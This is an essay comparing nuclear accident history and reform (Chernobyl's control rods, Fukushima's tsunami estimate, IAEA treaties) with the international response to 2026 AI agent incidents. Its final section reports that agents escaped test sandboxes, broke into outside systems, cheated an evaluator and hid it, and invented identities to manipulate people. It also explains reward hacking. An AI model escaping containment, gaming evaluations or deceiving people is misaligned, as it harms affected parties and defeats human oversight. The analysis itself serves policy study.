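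Governments did agree on several voluntary measures, some without an accident to prompt them. In 1963 four Nordic countries had signed an agreement with the IAEA on helping each other in a nuclear emergency. The agency had also tried for years to collect reports on faults at power stations, but met resistance, apparently because manufacturers and operators considered the information confidential. In 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a group of mostly Western countries, started work on its own reporting system. It began a two-year trial in January 1980, and in 1983 the IAEA opened the system to its members outside the NEA.

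Governments made modest use of the system, filing 87 reports in 1984 and 231 in 1985, fewer than one per power reactor worldwide. Britain and Canada, both with large nuclear industries, joined only in 1986. In the early 1980s the IAEA also began sending teams of experts, called Operational Safety Review Teams, to power stations that invited them. No American plant hosted one until 1987, and no Soviet plant until 1988.

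The most telling of these measures dealt with radioactive releases that cross borders. In May 1984 experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, met to consider what a government should tell its neighbours about such a release. The IAEA published their advice in 1985 as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*. The experts recommended that neighbouring countries agree in advance on what to report, exchange telephone numbers that would be answered day and night, and test the lines often. They also discussed what to do if the two governments spoke different languages. Fifteen months after the guidelines were published, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and other governments learned of it from radiation detectors in Sweden.

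### Control rods that sped up the reaction

The reactor at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a large Soviet design with two features that were dangerous together. Its cooling water absorbs neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. When the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer of them, so the reaction can speed up, produce more heat and boil more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, because the steam bubbles are known as "voids".

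The second feature was in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to slow or stop the reaction. A length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. When operators raised a rod all the way, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When they lowered the rod again, the graphite replaced that water, which could speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core for the first few of the 18 seconds the rod took to go all the way in.

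Engineers had strong warnings of both problems. In November 1975, fuel overheated and a channel burst in the first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but a government commission later recommended studying a faster shutdown system, which suggests that its members suspected the design. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, includes the report of a later Soviet inquiry, which makes this argument and adds that nobody told the people running other RBMK reactors the real causes.

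After the Leningrad accident, a new rule required operators to shut the reactor down if they had fewer than the equivalent of 15 rods left in the core. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. The documentation did not mention that with too few rods inserted, an emergency shutdown could raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it.

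Engineers measured the control-rod flaw directly in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl, which later exploded. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised to change the rods. He also recommended that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 of the 211 rods. Nobody changed the rods or adopted the limit. According to the IAEA group, people widely assumed that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never arise. The Soviet inquiry found that the limit alone would still have allowed some dangerous arrangements of rods, but it thought the full set of 1983 proposals might have prevented the disaster.

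On the night of 25–26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the pumps until backup generators started. The power fell far below the planned level, and they withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it again. According to later calculations, the equivalent of eight rods remained in the core. At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which began lowering the rods back into the core. Three seconds later alarms registered a surge in power, and within seconds the reactor exploded. The IAEA group could not establish for certain what began the surge, but thought the lowering of the rods was probably decisive.

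The operators had broken the 15-rod rule, but nobody had explained to them what it was for. AI companies could create a similar danger by telling customers to keep a safeguard switched on while treating the failure that prompted it as a trade secret.

### Six years to get the cause right

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov went to Vienna to explain the Chernobyl accident to foreign experts. The delegation mainly blamed the operators. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA's advisory group based its first report, INSAG-1, on this account.

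Fischer, a former IAEA official, remembers the Soviet experts as remarkably open, but they had left out the flaw in the control rods. Some Western analysts who simulated the explosion found that steam alone did not produce a large enough surge, and worked out that the rods might have contributed. Soviet experts confirmed this in 1987. In 1992 INSAG-7 shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design and the organisations responsible for it. It also withdrew several of the group's earlier accusations, including the claim that staff had broken a rule against running the reactor at low power, because no such rule had existed.

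The IAEA group publicly changed its stated beliefs, but it took six years and the end of the Soviet Union. Investigators of a major AI incident could be wrong for just as long if they had to rely on the developer's account. An outside team could at least try to reproduce the failure, as the Western analysts did, but it would need access to the model.

Soviet engineers acted much faster. Within six weeks of the explosion, officials announced changes that included doubling the minimum number of rods in the core and keeping every full-length rod at least partly inserted. The Soviet inquiry saw this speed as evidence that the designers had already known what was wrong.

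### Two treaties in five months

The IAEA's members could see what was wrong with international rules without knowing much about the reactor. The Soviet government had not told its neighbours that a radioactive cloud was drifting over them, and no treaty had required it to. Hans Blix, Eklund's successor, went to Moscow in early May. He told the agency's members, in an account published by the IAEA, that the Soviet Union had promised on 9 May to share information about the accident. In May and June the board that had turned Eklund down authorised work on both treaties he had wanted, and government experts wrote them in July and August. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) was ready for signature on 26 September, five months after the explosion, along with a second convention on assistance in an emergency. The first took effect a month later and the second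 in February 1987.

The experts could write so fast partly because the law that Chernobyl prompted was based on existing advice. The notification convention applies to releases that cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", the same words that an earlier group of experts had used in their 1984 guidelines.

The treaty, however, covers only accidents that could affect other countries, not faults that cause no harm. A legal study, *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, proposed amending it to cover lesser incidents. Governments have not done so, so they still need not report an event like the one at Davis-Besse. The treaty also sets no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear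 complex. Russian officials denied that Mayak was the source, and no government reported an accident.

Brazil invoked the assistance convention as early as 1987, after scrap dealers in the city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned medical radiation source and people handled the glowing powder inside. At least four of them died.

Chernobyl also brought the agency more money and more invitations. According to a UK government record of an IAEA meeting in October 1986, the agency wanted to add $2 million to its $6 million nuclear safety budget and create about 15 professional posts. The Soviet attitude to outsiders also changed. Before 1986, according to the Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl*, the government had classified even technical information about Three Mile Island. By the summer of 1992, IAEA teams that analyse safety incidents had visited Chernobyl and another RBMK station, at Kursk in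 Russia.

### A club of operators and a treaty without inspectors

In May 1989 companies and state bodies that ran nuclear power stations on both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They modelled it on INPO and did not have to wait for governments to agree on a treaty. Members visit one another's plants, exchange reports of faults and compare their performance. Western operators had learned from Chernobyl that an accident in a country they knew little about could turn their own voters against nuclear power, and Soviet operators wanted help.

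WANO now has more than 120 members, which together run over 430 reactors. It has had more trouble than INPO pressuring its members, because it has no common insurance fund behind it and some of its members are government bodies. For many years members could put off a visit or ignore its results. They made the visits more frequent only after Fukushima.

Governments took eight years to agree on a treaty about how to run reactors safely. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in June 1994, applies to civilian nuclear power stations on land. It requires each country to give a regulator enough money and authority, keep that regulator separate from anyone who promotes nuclear power, assess its plants' safety, and prepare for emergencies. Every three years each government reports on how it is meeting these duties, and the others read the report and ask questions. The convention provides for no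 inspectors or penalties.

The drafters put general duties in the treaty and left out the IAEA's detailed safety codes, so the codes do not bind anyone. Fischer explains that the drafters feared "petrification", since amending a treaty takes years and engineers often revise their standards. Anyone drafting a treaty on AI would face a more acute version of this problem, because methods of testing AI models change within months.

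It is hard to say how much Chernobyl contributed to the 1994 treaty. Negotiations began after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Western experts had seen the condition of reactors in Eastern Europe. The disaster played a part, but so did routine inspections and the political change that made them possible.

### The wave that the company had calculated

The Fukushima Daiichi power station stood on Japan's Pacific coast, with its main buildings ten metres above the sea. Its designers had prepared for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on a wave that crossed the ocean from Chile in 1960. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002, after Japanese civil engineers published a new method for calculating tsunami heights. That same year, a government committee of earthquake experts concluded that a very large tsunami could start almost anywhere along the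 offshore trench, including the stretch facing Fukushima, where none had been recorded.

In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO applied the committee's conclusion to the site and calculated that a tsunami there could reach up to 15.7 metres. Senior managers doubted the premise and asked the civil engineers' society to study it further. Protecting the plant would have cost tens of billions of yen, and admitting that it needed protection might have meant closing it during construction. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

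Nuclear plants outside Japan had flooded before the Fukushima accident. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais power station in France and knocked out some of its safety equipment, and in 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded pumps at a plant near Madras. The tsunami led Japan's regulator to set up a study group with the power companies. By 2006 the group had warned that a wave higher than the ground at the Fukushima plant could cut off all its electrical power.

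Four days after TEPCO reported its estimate, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a wave about 14 metres high over the site. The wave flooded the backup generators and electrical switchboards, many of which were in basements. Without power, operators could not keep the reactors cool, and three cores melted. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

The Tokai power station, farther down the coast, shows that people could have used such estimates. After the prefecture published a forecast of tsunami heights, the plant's owner raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 metres to 6.1. Workers had nearly finished sealing the wall when a wave of about 5.4 metres arrived. The plant lost one of its three backup generators, but the reactor cooled down safely. However, the owner had needed to add only 1.2 metres to the wall.

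Japan had also been a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety since it took effect, but its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Other governments had read Japan's reports at the review meetings, and an IAEA team that visited in 2007 decided that the regulator was independent in practice and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. In 2012 the Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry found instead that the regulator had given way to the companies it supervised. Japan then created a separate regulator. Visits by foreign experts are a weak safeguard if the experts are too polite to report the problems they see.

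### Why Fukushima produced no treaty

In June 2011 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed that international teams review one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. Governments that wanted to keep control of their own plants objected. The action plan that the agency's members endorsed in September only encouraged countries to invite review teams, and asked those with nuclear power stations to voluntarily host at least one visit each within three years.

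Switzerland next tried to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Its 2013 proposal would have required countries to design and build power stations so that even a serious accident would not contaminate the surrounding land for years. Countries would also have had to use the same aim to identify improvements to existing plants. The second requirement was the controversial one, because most of the world's reactors were decades old and rebuilding them would be expensive.

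European governments generally supported the amendment, while the United States and Russia were among those opposed. American officials argued that countries could improve safety faster without it. An amendment would have needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties, which could take many years, and it would have bound only those that ratified it. These objections were reasonable, but they also suited the United States, which had about a hundred ageing reactors. In February 2015, a diplomatic conference dropped the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has no legal force. The declaration keeps the Swiss aim for new plants and asks governments to make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to existing ones in good time.

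Many countries did make their plants safer after Fukushima, but under national rules. European governments tested all their reactors against extreme earthquakes and floods, and American companies bought portable pumps and generators that they could bring to a damaged plant. Chernobyl had exposed a gap that governments could close by promising to notify each other of accidents, which would cost almost nothing until one happened. Fukushima showed that owners of old plants might have to spend a great deal, and governments that accepted this for themselves would not let other countries hold them to it.

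### Whether accidents became rarer

If the nuclear industry learned from its accidents, it should have had fewer afterwards. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette tested this in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017). They gathered information on nuclear accidents and incidents from published sources and estimated the cost of each, including property damage and lost production. For each year, they then divided the number of events that cost more than $20 million in 2013 prices by the number of reactors running.

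The rate fell from the 1970s onwards, with a significant drop after Chernobyl, to about 0.003 events per reactor per year, or slightly more than one a year across the world's reactors. The median cost of an event fell by more than two-thirds after Three Mile Island. Both results are consistent with operators learning to prevent ordinary accidents and to limit the damage from those that still happened.

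The worst accidents followed a different pattern. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Wheatley and colleagues found that after 1979 the chance of an event costing more than some amount *x* fell roughly in proportion to *x* to the power of −0.5 or −0.6. With an exponent of −0.5, an accident a hundred times as costly is only ten times as rare. Under such a distribution the average cost never stabilizes as more events occur, because eventually one costs more than all the previous ones combined. Judging the industry's safety by its average year would therefore be badly misleading.

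A long period without a severe accident is also weak evidence that one is unlikely. Across the range of models that Wheatley and colleagues used, there is an even chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. At those rates, the chance of going 25 years without one is between 75 and 89 per cent. Operators in 2010 could therefore infer very little about the likelihood of a disaster from the roughly 25 years without one since Chernobyl.

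The study cannot show that Chernobyl caused the improvement. The disaster affected every country's nuclear industry at once, so none can serve as a comparison. Engineers were also gaining experience with their reactors, and the accident rate had been falling before 1986. The records are patchy, particularly for the Soviet Union, where officials concealed accidents. If many early ones are missing, the true drop was larger than the study found. Costs depend partly on politics, because an accident is more expensive when the government evacuates a wide area. The conclusions about very large accidents rest on a handful of cases, with too little time since Fukushima to tell whether the reforms that followed it worked.

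### Where the warnings stopped

The essential knowledge existed before all three accidents, but different obstacles kept it from being acted on. Before Three Mile Island, engineers at the manufacturer and the regulator had it, but it never reached the operators who needed it. A clear letter to a few power companies would probably have prevented the accident and cost almost nothing. Before Chernobyl, the designers did write to the plants about the rods, but nobody had both the duty and the power to insist on a remedy. TEPCO's managers had the estimate themselves and could afford to act on it, but they chose to ask for another study.

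Better reporting would therefore have helped most at Three Mile Island and least at Fukushima. Schemes for reporting AI incidents will likewise help least if the people who receive the reports would also have to pay for the remedy.

These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Investigators start from a disaster and search backwards for warnings, so they seldom count the ones that no disaster followed. By April 1997 the international reporting system held 2,522 reports, and an engineer reading them could not have known which, if any, described the next catastrophe. Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the tsunami estimate was reliable enough to oblige TEPCO's managers to act. But Dunn and the engineers at Ignalina had seen a specific fault, understood how it worked and proposed a remedy.

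The history of the reforms shows what the disasters added.

| Measure | Before the disaster | What changed after it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report an accident to other countries | The IAEA's board refused a treaty after Three Mile Island; voluntary guidelines followed in 1985 | A binding treaty five months after Chernobyl |
| Help in an emergency | A Nordic agreement in 1963; Eklund's proposal for a wider treaty failed | A binding treaty in 1986 |
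| Sharing reports of faults | Western countries took the first steps in 1978 | Three Mile Island sped up the work; reporting stayed voluntary |
| Visits by outside experts | The IAEA gave up its limited right to inspect safety in 1976 | INPO after Three Mile Island and WANO after Chernobyl; IAEA visits still by invitation after Fukushima |
| Safety standards for reactors | Voluntary IAEA codes from 1974 | General duties in the 1994 treaty; the detailed codes never became binding |
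| Improvements to old reactors | Left to each country | Still left to each country; the 2015 declaration has no legal force |

Talks produced the codes, the first reporting system and the wording later used in the notification treaty without a disaster to force agreement. Governments accepted a legal duty to report accidents only after a disaster. They had refused one seven years earlier, after an accident that endangered nobody outside Pennsylvania. It also took a disaster to get American companies to open their plants to competitors' engineers, and to get Soviet ministries to repair a fault they had known about for more than two years. These changes have mostly lasted.

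No reactor accident, not even Chernobyl or Fukushima, has persuaded governments to let an international body inspect civilian plants for safety without an invitation. Governments want to keep the right to decide how much to spend on safety at home. They do not object to inspection itself, since they have accepted IAEA inspectors who check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to make bombs.

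## What international bodies did after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the AI industry had an accident much like the one at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977. People stopped it in time, but it exposed a fault that could do far more damage in a more powerful system. The nuclear industry failed to act on the Davis-Besse warning in the eighteen months before Three Mile Island. The UN and the two leading AI powers took up the AI accident within about two months, and their ongoing response is a test of whether international institutions can learn from near misses.

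### The incidents and what followed

Between May and July, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Some agents escaped their test environments and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. The UN Panel's summary of its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. They communicated between test runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. No human directed the agents' individual steps.

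Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is one action every 25 seconds on average. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests.

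*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions two more incidents. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

These incidents did far less harm than the catastrophes people fear, and Tinsley and Dillon's experiments suggest that officials could interpret them in two ways. Since OpenAI stopped its agents, one official might conclude that companies can control these systems, and another that they nearly failed to control them.

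| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the intrusion |
| 26 August | A fuller account appears |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its first thematic brief |
| 23 September | The Security Council meets on the safety risks of advanced AI |
| 25 September | The White House announces a US–China dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 11 November | The US Treasury releases remarks describing the channel as still in development |
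| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| Late November | A UN committee approves a non-binding draft resolution |

The incident was one of several reasons the Security Council met nine weeks after the first disclosure. World leaders already gather in New York every September. A researcher named Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had since called for stricter regulation. The Panel had also published a preliminary report in early July, when Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). So when the incident became public, the UN already had an expert body that could explain it, much as the IAEA already existed when Chernobyl exploded.

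### What the Panel concluded, and what it left open

The Panel warned in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones, which may be harder to monitor and better at finding loopholes. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's two chairs, listed three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control: an agent must have a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended; be capable of pursuing it; and be in an environment that allows it to. Bengio said that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

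The brief explains how training can produce such goals. Developers score an agent's attempts at a task and adjust the agent to do more of whatever scored well. The agent may learn to score well without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the scoring itself, perhaps by editing the file that stores its scores.

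The Panel concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, an immediate problem that companies could fix with methods they already know. Its more serious conclusion was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If that is right, safeguards that work today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them.

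The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage their risks but made no recommendations, because its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

The UN's radiation committee showed similar restraint in 1958, when it described the dangers of fallout but would not call for an end to testing. Rival governments accept descriptions more easily than instructions. A numerical estimate from the Panel might also have done harm. The Geneva experts of 1958 put numbers on judgements that were partly guesswork, and American scientists soon disowned some of those numbers. But the Panel's restraint does not resolve the evidence dilemma, because a minister who reads the brief will understand how an agent might escape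 control but will not know whether the danger justifies slowing down an industry.

The evidence behind the brief is better than what the IAEA's advisers had in August 1986, when they relied on a Soviet account that omitted the flaw in the control rods. The Panel could compare disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face, which had different interests. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had also investigated independently. The Panel's findings do not need the UN's approval. However, the Panel released the brief unedited so that leaders would have it in time for the General Assembly, and may still revise it.

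It found that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. Engineers at individual nuclear plants had the same difficulty, and the remedy was to pool fault reports from many plants.

### Whether the machine or the company failed

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel blamed the wrong party, because the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. In their view, agents will take harmful shortcuts if developers give them a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforce any norms. They see the incident as an ordinary failure of secure design and oversight rather than evidence of a new kind of danger.

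The critics also object to the Panel's language. The brief says agents "willingly" risked getting no reward in order to benefit the group, and compares some of their written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. Tucker and colleagues reply that such text shows only what a model is likely to write given its training data and input, and is not evidence of intention. They add that stories about startling machines help companies advertise their products. They also complain that the Panel itself is opaque, and that it based its case for action on a contested theory of catastrophe when companies' legal liability was reason enough.

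The Panel had anticipated part of this. It named poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and its brief traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The brief also discusses liability, but points out that courts would struggle to decide what caused an AI accident and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses might be too large for one company to pay. Tan's proposal for safety deposits has the same limit.

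A better reply is that the critics' own account describes misalignment. OpenAI did not want its agents to break into another company. If agents that work as built will do so anyway, developers do not yet know how to build agents that pursue a goal only by acceptable means. This is true whether or not the agents have anything like intentions. OpenAI could still have been negligent. At Chernobyl, both the operators and the reactor's design were at fault, though the first international report concentrated on the operators. An inquiry that looked only at OpenAI's management could miss a fault in how the whole industry trains its agents.

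Tucker and colleagues make a stronger case about motives. Investigators can establish from the altered answers themselves that agents hid their cheating, but they have to trust an agent's own words to say that it made a sacrifice for other agents. The critics are also right that liability suits an accident like this one, which had a known company behind it and a known victim. Bengio agrees at least in part, since he told the Security Council two days after the brief appeared that developers should have to carry liability insurance.

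Experience could settle much of this argument. The critics' explanation will look sufficient if companies that fix their basic security stop having such incidents, but not if more capable agents keep getting out of well-secured tests. The answer matters for international institutions because national courts and regulators can on their own punish careless companies, whereas a flaw in training methods that every developer uses would affect all countries.

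### What the Security Council heard

The Council had also debated AI a year earlier, on 24 September 2025. Members then worried mainly about military misuse and digital inequality, and disagreed about whether to govern the technology centrally or country by country, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that the meeting of 23 September 2026 was the Council's first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, convened the meeting and justified it partly by the risk of misuse, arguing that AI gives more people access to dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.

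Bengio went much further than the Panel he chairs. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he proposed that governments license frontier AI as they do medicines and aircraft, and that developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before deploying it. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them, saying that the race "is the product of choices" the companies have made. The proposals were Bengio's own, and the Panel's other members did not endorse them by serving with him, but a government that dislikes them may find it harder to treat the Panel as neutral.

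Sam Altman told the UN Security Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI," and Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Both asked governments for safeguards. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions (Reuters, 2026, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Amodei wanted states to develop ways to assess what frontier models can do and to verify one another's commitments, along with common standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse.

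Statements like these are unusual from people who sell the product. They would be good evidence of what the speakers believe if they clearly went against the speakers' interests, but it is not clear that they do. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt, and leading companies might also welcome rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not ignore the warnings from company leaders "because they are right".

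Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global governance, and offered allies a share in the benefits. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Each position suited the country that held it, because the United States has the leading companies and would lose more under common limits than China, which is behind.

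The Council can impose binding obligations, but the United States and China can each veto them, so the meeting did more to document the danger than to advance a rule. In this it resembled the early atomic talks, except that in 1946 the country with the lead in atomic technology proposed international control.

### What would count as an incident

The speakers in New York agreed most about reporting. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one, and said developers should report every security incident. According to Xinhua, Altman wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, along with secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another of new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents "significant to global security". *US and China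 agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American government suggested a narrower system to China, for alerts about incidents that threaten national security.

These proposals set different thresholds. Bengio's would have required OpenAI to report the intrusion at Hugging Face. The American proposal might not have, because one American company's agents had broken into another American company, and it is hard to say whose national security they threatened. The treaty on nuclear accidents has the same gap, since it leaves out faults that harm nobody abroad, such as a stuck valve. An AI treaty with a similar threshold would leave out most near misses, the events that institutions most need to learn from before a catastrophe.

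A reporting threshold can also be too low. Agents that look for shortcuts during a test may be common, and if developers reported every case, nobody could read all the reports. The nuclear industry deals with this by keeping two systems separate. Governments quickly notify each other about the few accidents that cross borders, while engineers collect thousands of smaller faults and study them more slowly. AI probably needs both systems too. The second would depend on companies being willing to describe their failures to competitors, which American power companies agreed to do only after Three Mile Island.

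Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Seismologists made a similar change during their trials for the test ban, when they went from exchanging summaries to complete recordings. Full traces would likewise let outsiders check a company's explanation, and might help settle the dispute between the Panel and its critics. But attackers could also use them to learn how to repeat a break-in, so companies would have reason to resist sharing them widely.

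Delangue, like Tucker and colleagues, warned against describing AI in human terms or with images from science fiction. His caution carries some weight because, as head of the company that the agents had attacked, he might have been expected to play up the danger.

### A hotline for machines

Two days after the Council meeting, the United States and China reached an agreement of their own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for an incident channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi Jinping's state visit. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name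 for AI.

The Chinese government confirmed the agreement the next day in almost the same words. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The designers of the real hotline had settled many practical details that the AI channel still lacked in November.

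| | Hotline of 1963 | US–China channel of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency, which the two leaders judged for themselves | An incident, which the White House fact sheet does not define |
| Operators | Military staff and translators at the Pentagon, with counterparts in Moscow | No details in Bessent's remarks of 11 November |
| Response time | Open day and night; each government had to deliver messages promptly to its leader; no deadline for replies | "Prompt" notices, with no stated time limit |
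| Time from agreement to use | About ten weeks | Still in development after almost seven weeks |

The 1963 agreement did not define an emergency either, so the lack of a definition is not as serious a flaw as it may seem. That agreement did not need one, because Kennedy and Khrushchev could hardly have missed a confrontation between their own armed forces. An AI incident, however, may begin inside a private company, and the government may be among the last to hear of it. Australia's prime minister told the public about an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a health statistics database on the day the Council met. If this was the break-in that other reports date to June, the public learned of it about three months late. Washington cannot alert Beijing until the company has told Washington, so the channel will work only if each country makes its own developers report quickly.

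Speed is a harder problem than it was in 1963. Khrushchev's letter took twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In that time, OpenAI's agents would have taken roughly 1,760 actions at the rate Hugging Face recorded. Engineers, rather than officials translating messages, would have to stop an agent in the middle of an attack, using procedures that governments and companies had agreed on beforehand. Mengesha's registry of response plans would require such procedures.

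The channel could still prevent a misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power station during a test. Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and might retaliate, much as the captain of the submarine B-59 nearly did when he thought war had begun. A quick message explaining that nobody had ordered the attack might stop them, if they believed it. But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. The channel would be more useful if the sender could support its claim with evidence such as agent traces, but sharing them would show a rival how the sender's most advanced systems behave.

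Neither country gave up anything in the race by agreeing to the channel, just as neither superpower gave up weapons for the hotline. Kratsios made this explicit when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### What the November meetings added

In remarks the US Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent described the channel as a way to give prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models. He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The hotline took more than seven weeks to build, so the channel was not yet late.

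The one new element Bessent added was a plan for the two governments to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models and testing them before release. By Ding's reasoning about nuclear locks, this is a promising subject, because rivals can describe the principle of a good test without handing over a model.

On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two governments would have to decide which actions are major and whether an officer who approves a computer's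 list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved. Each would also need a way to check the other's compliance, since satellite images can't show whether an officer made a decision.

The Shenzhen understanding also addressed a different danger from the one that appeared in July. A promise to keep humans in charge of air strikes would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were not weapons and no commander had asked them to choose targets.

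The competition continued alongside the talks. In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad that Chinese firms can rent. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the UN committee vote of late November, the United States opposed a resolution even though it was non-binding.

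### Signs of changed belief

Governments paid far more attention to AI in 2026 than before. Delegations mentioned it in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. The Security Council's discussions are better evidence of concern about AI's dangers, because a speech can mention AI without calling it dangerous. The Council's members moved from mostly discussing what people might do with AI in 2025 to discussing what AI systems might do against people's instructions in 2026.

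Officials in Washington and Beijing at first judged the warnings by who would benefit from them. Trump called fears for human survival a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. These accusations contradict each other, and they fit the pattern Sears described, in which each side fears its rival more than the danger they share. Within weeks, the two governments still agreed to exchange views on the risks.

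Trump does not seem to have changed his mind much. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts his repeated dismissal of AI's threat to humanity with Xi's more measured statement that AI must develop under human control. Bessent, however, spoke in November of risks that both countries share. If the American government keeps its goal of winning and adds an alarm system, it has changed its means but not its ends, which Nye would call simple learning.

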